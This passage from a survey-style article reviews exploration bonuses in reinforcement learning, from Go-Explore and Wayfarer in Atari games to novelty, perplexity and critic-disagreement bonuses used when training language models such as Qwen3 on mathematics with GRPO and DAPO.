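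The search failed in Montezuma's Revenge when Mhammedi and Cohan removed the novelty measure, so novelty was essential there. The measure was the same RND error that gives a score of 8,152 when used as a reward bonus. This suggests that much of the difficulty lies in training a policy on a bonus that keeps changing, rather than in recognising what is new. The search also follows the rule by design, because it selects copies by score and uses novelty only to break ties, as when rewards are sparse and no copy has scored. But the method needs a simulator that it can reset to any saved state, and Mhammedi and Cohan also made the task easier, for instance by switching off the timer in Pitfall! during the search.

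The games are still hard without resets. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) presents Wayfarer, an agent that learns from a single copy of the game and uses no novelty bonus. Wayfarer learns features that change slowly as it plays, such as which part of the map it is in, and trains each skill to increase or decrease one feature. Within the first 6% of training on Private Eye, it learned a skill that fetches a gun, which takes about 600 correct decisions. On ten games chosen for their difficulty, Wayfarer beat the other agents that learn from a single copy, but its median score was 69% of the human level, and in Pitfall! it did not score above zero.

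Montezuma's Revenge remains a popular test, but a poor one for comparing bonuses. Its rewards come in large jumps, so the average of a few runs depends heavily on how many got past a certain door. Training budgets also differ widely. Hou and colleagues report that an agent using their learning-progress bonus began to score within 20 million steps, while one using RND needed 50 million and their own version of Never Give Up earned nothing in that time. The original Never Give Up trained for 35 billion frames.

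More runs don't make up for a missing control. *TopoExplore* (2026) used 200 random seeds to test a version of Go-Explore with an added signal based on the shape of the explored region. This version scored higher than plain Go-Explore, but it also had bonuses for doors and keys. The test did not include plain Go-Explore with those bonuses, so they may account for all of the gain.

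## Which kind of bonus helps when language models are trained by reinforcement learning?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the question plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and a whole answer is an episode. In mathematics and programming, a program can check the result, so the model usually gets a single reward for a correct answer. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) says exploration is hard here because the intermediate steps earn no reward and one early mistake can ruin a long chain of reasoning.

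Training starts from a model that has already learned from an enormous amount of text, so it can solve some problems from the outset. A model that picked tokens at random would practically never solve one, as in a much longer version of the sparse chain of twenty states. *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that the small open model Qwen3-4B-Base answered 23.1% of the questions in the MATH benchmark correctly before any reinforcement learning. On the harder AIME 2024 competition, it was right 1.5% of the time. If it had that same chance on every AIME question, 16 attempts per question would solve about 21% of them. They solved only 8.4%, so the successes came from a few questions, and the model had almost no chance on most of the others. Rewards are therefore dense for some questions and sparse for others within the same training run.

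Most of the methods below build on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each question, and each answer gets the advantage

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

where r is the answer's reward. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is about 2.6 and that of each wrong answer is about −0.4. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

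Pretraining also creates a new problem, because the model starts with a variety of answers that it can lose during reinforcement learning. Suppose it solves question A 40% of the time and question B 2% of the time, and training raises A to 95% but lowers B to 0%. Average accuracy (pass@1) rises from 21% to 47.5%. But the chance that at least one of 256 answers is correct, called pass@256, falls from nearly 100% to 50% on average. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) cites several reports that reinforcement learning raises pass@1 and lowers pass@k for larger k. A bonus could therefore help a language model find a first correct answer or keep producing different correct answers.

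### Disagreement among critics

GRPO has no value network, so Dai and colleagues used PPO to measure value uncertainty. PPO's critic predicts the final reward from the question and a partial answer. They gave the critic up to 16 heads on one shared language model and trained each head on its own sample of the data. The bonus for a token is the standard deviation of the heads' predictions for the text up to and including that token. Each head learns directly from the final reward, so even early in an answer, disagreement between the heads reflects uncertainty about that reward.

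The bonus enters the advantage of the token:

A + ω min( |A| / κ, α × standard deviation )

Here α scales the bonus, κ limits it to a fraction of the ordinary advantage, and ω is a weight that falls during training. With A = −0.6, κ = 3 and ω = 1, the bonus is at most 0.2, so the model still learns to avoid the token, but less strongly. Because of this limit, a token with zero advantage gets no bonus, however much the heads disagree. If the model never solves a question, the critic can learn to predict failure, and then both the advantages and the bonus shrink towards zero. The bonus therefore offers little help where the model earns no rewards.

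Dai and colleagues prove that the standard deviation across the heads converges to a count-based bonus if rewards and transitions are linear in known features. This bonus has the same form as the uncertainty from a Bayesian last layer, so value uncertainty is again hard to separate from novelty. During training, the average disagreement between the heads fell steadily, and it was lower on the training questions than on unfamiliar ones.

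With 16 heads, the average score on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.5 to 48.6. Four heads gave 48.5, and two gave almost no improvement. These differences are small for benchmarks that include the AIME contests, which have only 30 questions a year. The method also replaces the single critic's estimate with the average of the heads' estimates, so some of the gain may come from better estimates rather than exploration, as it did for the Atari agents that took a majority vote.

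For GRPO, Dai and colleagues used a simpler signal, the model's surprise at its own answer:

B = −(1/T) Σ log π(token)

where T is the number of tokens and π is the probability the model gave to each token it wrote. This is the logarithm of the answer's perplexity. They add it to the reward with the same kind of limit. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, with ω = α = 1 and κ = 2. An answer whose tokens all had a probability of 0.9 gets a bonus of 0.11, and one whose tokens had a probability of 0.7 gets 0.36. The rewards are then:

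| | Confident answer | Surprising answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.11 | 1.36 |
| Wrong | −0.89 | −0.64 |

The bonus penalizes confident mistakes most heavily and gives the largest reward to correct answers that the model was unlikely to write. The average score rose from 48.2 to 50.6 when the bonus faded over training, but stayed at 48.2 when its weight was constant. The best schedule kept the bonus strong at first and then removed it abruptly. Under plain GRPO, the model also became as confident in its wrong answers as in its correct ones, while the bonus preserved the difference in confidence.

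The perplexity bonus added 2.4 points, about the same as the 2.1 points from the critics. The two bonuses were tested with different algorithms, so the results don't show which is better, but they give no reason to think that value uncertainty has an advantage here.

### Novelty among answers

Dai and colleagues had first tried turning each answer into a list of numbers, sorting these lists into cells and counting how many fell into each. Most answers landed in the same cell or in neighbouring ones, so the counts hardly distinguished one line of reasoning from another.

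Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, avoid cells by using a continuous measure like that of E3B. They average the language model's last-layer activations over all the tokens of an answer, which gives a list of features h. The bonus for answer i is

b = hᵢᵀ M⁻¹ hᵢ, with M = λI + Σ hⱼhⱼᵀ

where the sum runs over all answers in the group, including answer i, and λ is a small constant. Statisticians call this a leverage score. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, explain it as how strongly one answer influences a linear model fitted to all of them. They use the same score, with a weight of 0.1, as an optional bonus for fiction writing, where no program can check the result.

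Suppose three of four answers have the features (1, 0) and the fourth has (0, 1). With λ = 0.01, the first three get a bonus of 0.33 each and the fourth gets 0.99. If all four had the same features, each would get 0.25. The reward for an answer is its correctness plus β times its bonus. The matrix M is reset for every batch, so the bonus, like other episodic bonuses, doesn't fade as the model gains experience.

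Tuyls and colleagues first tested the measure without training, using it to choose which answers from a large pool to send to the checker. For Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, this improved on random choice by more than 50% on four of the benchmarks, measured by the number of answers checked before a correct one appeared. The gain was largest on hard questions. But the weakest models got no benefit or did worse, probably because their features were poorer. The measure also failed when the pool came from sampling at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. Tuyls and colleagues suspect that such answers are less coherent and look novel without being correct. This would be a form of the noisy-television problem, in which a novelty bonus rewards meaningless randomness.

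They then trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with the bonus. Plain GRPO did better than the original model with few attempts per question but worse with many. The model trained with the bonus matched or exceeded the original with many attempts, but gave up a little performance with few. On AIME 2024, it solved as many questions with 80 attempts as plain GRPO did with 256. Its answers were also less likely under the original model, so the training did more than reinforce answers the original model already tended to give.

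#### Rewarding only correct answers

Adding a novelty bonus to the reward of every answer is risky with GRPO, because the algorithm rescales rewards within each group of answers. Suppose four answers are all wrong and their weighted bonuses are 0.003, 0.003, 0.003 and 0.009. After normalisation, the last answer has an advantage of 1.7, the same as a single correct answer among four would get. Training then reinforces the most novel wrong answer as strongly as it would reinforce that correct answer.

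Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, pay for novelty only if the answer is correct, and add it after the normalisation:

A + γ (1 − highest similarity) for a correct answer, A for a wrong one

A small separate model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the similarity between two answers to the same question is the cosine between their embeddings. If all six answers in a group are correct, the model learns nothing from them under plain GRPO. With this method, an answer whose highest similarity to another is 0.70 gets an advantage of 0.30, while one at 0.95 gets 0.05, so the model shifts towards the less common solution.

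If all six answers to a question are wrong, this bonus is zero. For such questions, Hu and colleagues find the partial answer during which the model's next-token probabilities were, on average, most concentrated, and have the model continue from there in a later batch. So on the questions with the sparsest rewards, their method favors what the model is most sure of. This certainty was only weakly correlated with the chance of success (about 0.23 among 600 partial answers).

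The average results for Qwen3-1.7B on six mathematics benchmarks were:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.1% | 66.4% |
| With continued partial answers only | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| With novelty only | 51.1% | 70.6% |
| With both | 52.0% | 73.2% |

Most of the improvement came from the novelty bonus, on questions that the model could already solve at least occasionally. This is nearly the reverse of the dense/sparse rule. The bonus keeps the model trying alternatives where rewards are available, but it can't help the model find the first reward.

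The choice of signal mattered too. When Hu and colleagues replaced the embeddings with the model's surprise, which is similar to Dai and colleagues' perplexity signal, the full method's pass@16 fell from 73.2% to 67.9%. Raising γ from 1 to 5 lowered it to 60.9%, below plain GRPO. On a second model, Nemotron-1.5B, the full method gained only 1.0 point in pass@1 and 2.6 points in pass@16.

### Separating exploration from optimisation

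A novelty bonus can also harm abilities that the training reward never checks. An Atari agent starts with nothing to forget, but a language model that trains on mathematics could lose much of its general knowledge without losing any reward. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, a study from October, therefore give exploration and optimisation to separate copies of the model:

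1. An explorer trains on correctness plus a novelty bonus.
2. A filter keeps only the explorer's correct answers that stay within a length limit and don't repeat themselves. It then takes the shortest one for each problem, up to 500 in total.
3. A student, which starts from the original model, learns to imitate these answers.
4. The student then trains by reinforcement learning on correctness alone.

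The explorer's bonus is RND's prediction error on the language model's activations, averaged over three intermediate layers. Like Hu and colleagues, Punjwani and Goldblum give the bonus only to correct answers, because giving it to all answers made training unstable.

Their baseline was DAPO, a variant of GRPO that lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster and discards groups in which all answers get the same reward. Each method had 300 training updates. In the new method, 200 went to the explorer and 100 to the student. The full version spread the same updates over several rounds and several explorers, and lowered the weight of the bonus from 0.75 to 0.25. The table gives average pass@1 and pass@64 on five mathematics benchmarks, in percent:

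| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.4 / 73.8 | 61.1 / 79.9 | 28.0 / 56.5 |
| DAPO | 45.6 / 74.6 | 62.6 / 81.1 | 29.6 / 60.1 |
| DAPO with the bonus added to its reward | 45.1 / 74.4 | 62.2 / 80.8 | 29.2 / 59.2 |
| DAPO with four times the updates | 47.3 / 76.2 | 63.6 / 82.8 | 30.9 / 62.4 |
| Explorer and student, one round | 48.9 / 77.8 | 64.7 / 84.5 | 32.2 / 64.6 |
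| Explorers and student, several rounds | 51.8 / 83.0 | 66.5 / 87.6 | 34.8 / 72.6 |

Adding the bonus directly to the reward made all three models slightly worse than plain DAPO, although their answers became more varied. Their scores on tests of knowledge, logic and following instructions also fell modestly below those of the original models. With separate copies, the same kind of bonus came with a clear improvement in mathematics and no such drop.

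The type of novelty bonus mattered less than where it was applied. In the single-round version on Qwen3-1.7B, RND averaged 48.9%, an elliptical bonus adapted from Tuyls and colleagues averaged 48.1%, and the distance to the nearest earlier answers averaged 47.4%. All three beat DAPO's 45.6%. The student could also learn from a considerably damaged explorer, but only up to a limit. On AIME 2024, with a bonus weight of 0.5, the explorer produced an average of 12.6 different final answers per problem and the student produced 9.9. With a weight of 2, the explorer produced 23.6 but the student produced only 7.9, fewer than the original model's 8.9.

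It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from novelty. Retraining on short, correct answers might help however they were produced. Punjwani and Goldblum show that the filter and the student's later training are both necessary, since removing either one left the AIME 2024 score slightly below DAPO's. They varied the weight of the bonus from 0.25 to 2, but running the same procedure with a weight of zero would better show how much the bonus contributes.

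Punjwani and Goldblum's result for the direct bonus also seems to conflict with the gains that Dai and Hu and their colleagues got without a second model. The methods differ in ways that could matter. Dai and colleagues faded their bonus out, and Hu and colleagues compared answers only with others to the same question, while the RND bonus kept a constant weight when added to DAPO. The baselines also ranked differently. DAPO was the strongest standard method in Punjwani and Goldblum's tests, but in Hu and colleagues' tests its pass@16 was 63.6%, below GRPO's 66.4%. The models were small and the runs short, so a bonus's advantage in one set-up may well not carry over to another.

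### Widening the search without a bonus

If the aim is a high pass@k, a designer can train for it directly. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, point out that exploration bonuses need careful tuning against the task reward, and develop a method that has no such trade-off. An answer gets credit for how much it improves on the best of K − 1 others. With rewards of 0 and 1, a correct answer therefore counts only when all the others fail, which has a probability of

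(1 − p)^(K−1)

if each answer is correct with probability p. For K = 8, this is 0.70 on a question with p = 0.05 and about one in ten million on a question with p = 0.9. Training effort thus moves to the questions that the model seldom solves. Their version outperformed GRPO and an entropy-based method on mathematics benchmarks. It still needs at least one correct answer to learn from.

The most direct evidence against the need for a bonus comes from Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with a search tool, using GRPO and 200 training questions. The hardest test questions require two searches in a row, where the second depends on what the first one finds. An example is the nationality of the director of a certain film. Zhai and colleagues counted how many of 100 such questions each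 model solved at least once in 64 attempts:

| Training | Solved | Newly solved | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77 | – | – |
| Imitation of expert searches | 73 | 3 | 7 |
| GRPO, correctness only | 81 | 5 | 1 |
| GRPO with a novelty bonus, stopped early | 78 | 4 | 3 |

An attempt earned a bonus of 0.1 if it retrieved a set of paragraphs that no other attempt in the batch had retrieved. Training on correctness alone increased the range of problems the agent could solve, and the agent trained with the bonus gained less.

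However, the run with the bonus stopped at step 700 of 1,000 because of a memory conflict on a shared computer. The run without it had also solved only 78 questions at step 850 and reached 81 by the end, so the missing steps could account for the whole difference. Zhai and colleagues call the comparison indicative and plan to repeat it.

The evidence for the widening comes from few questions. If the six questions that switched between solvable and unsolvable were each equally likely to switch in either direction, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. The original model would also fail all 64 attempts about half the time on a question it solves in 1% of attempts, making that question look unsolvable.

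Zhai and colleagues plausibly suggest that a bonus might add little in this task because reinforcement learning without one had not reduced the variety of searches, so a bonus had little to restore. In 64 attempts at a question, the original model produced about 40 different sequences of searches. GRPO without a bonus raised this to about 45, whereas imitating experts cut it to about 15.
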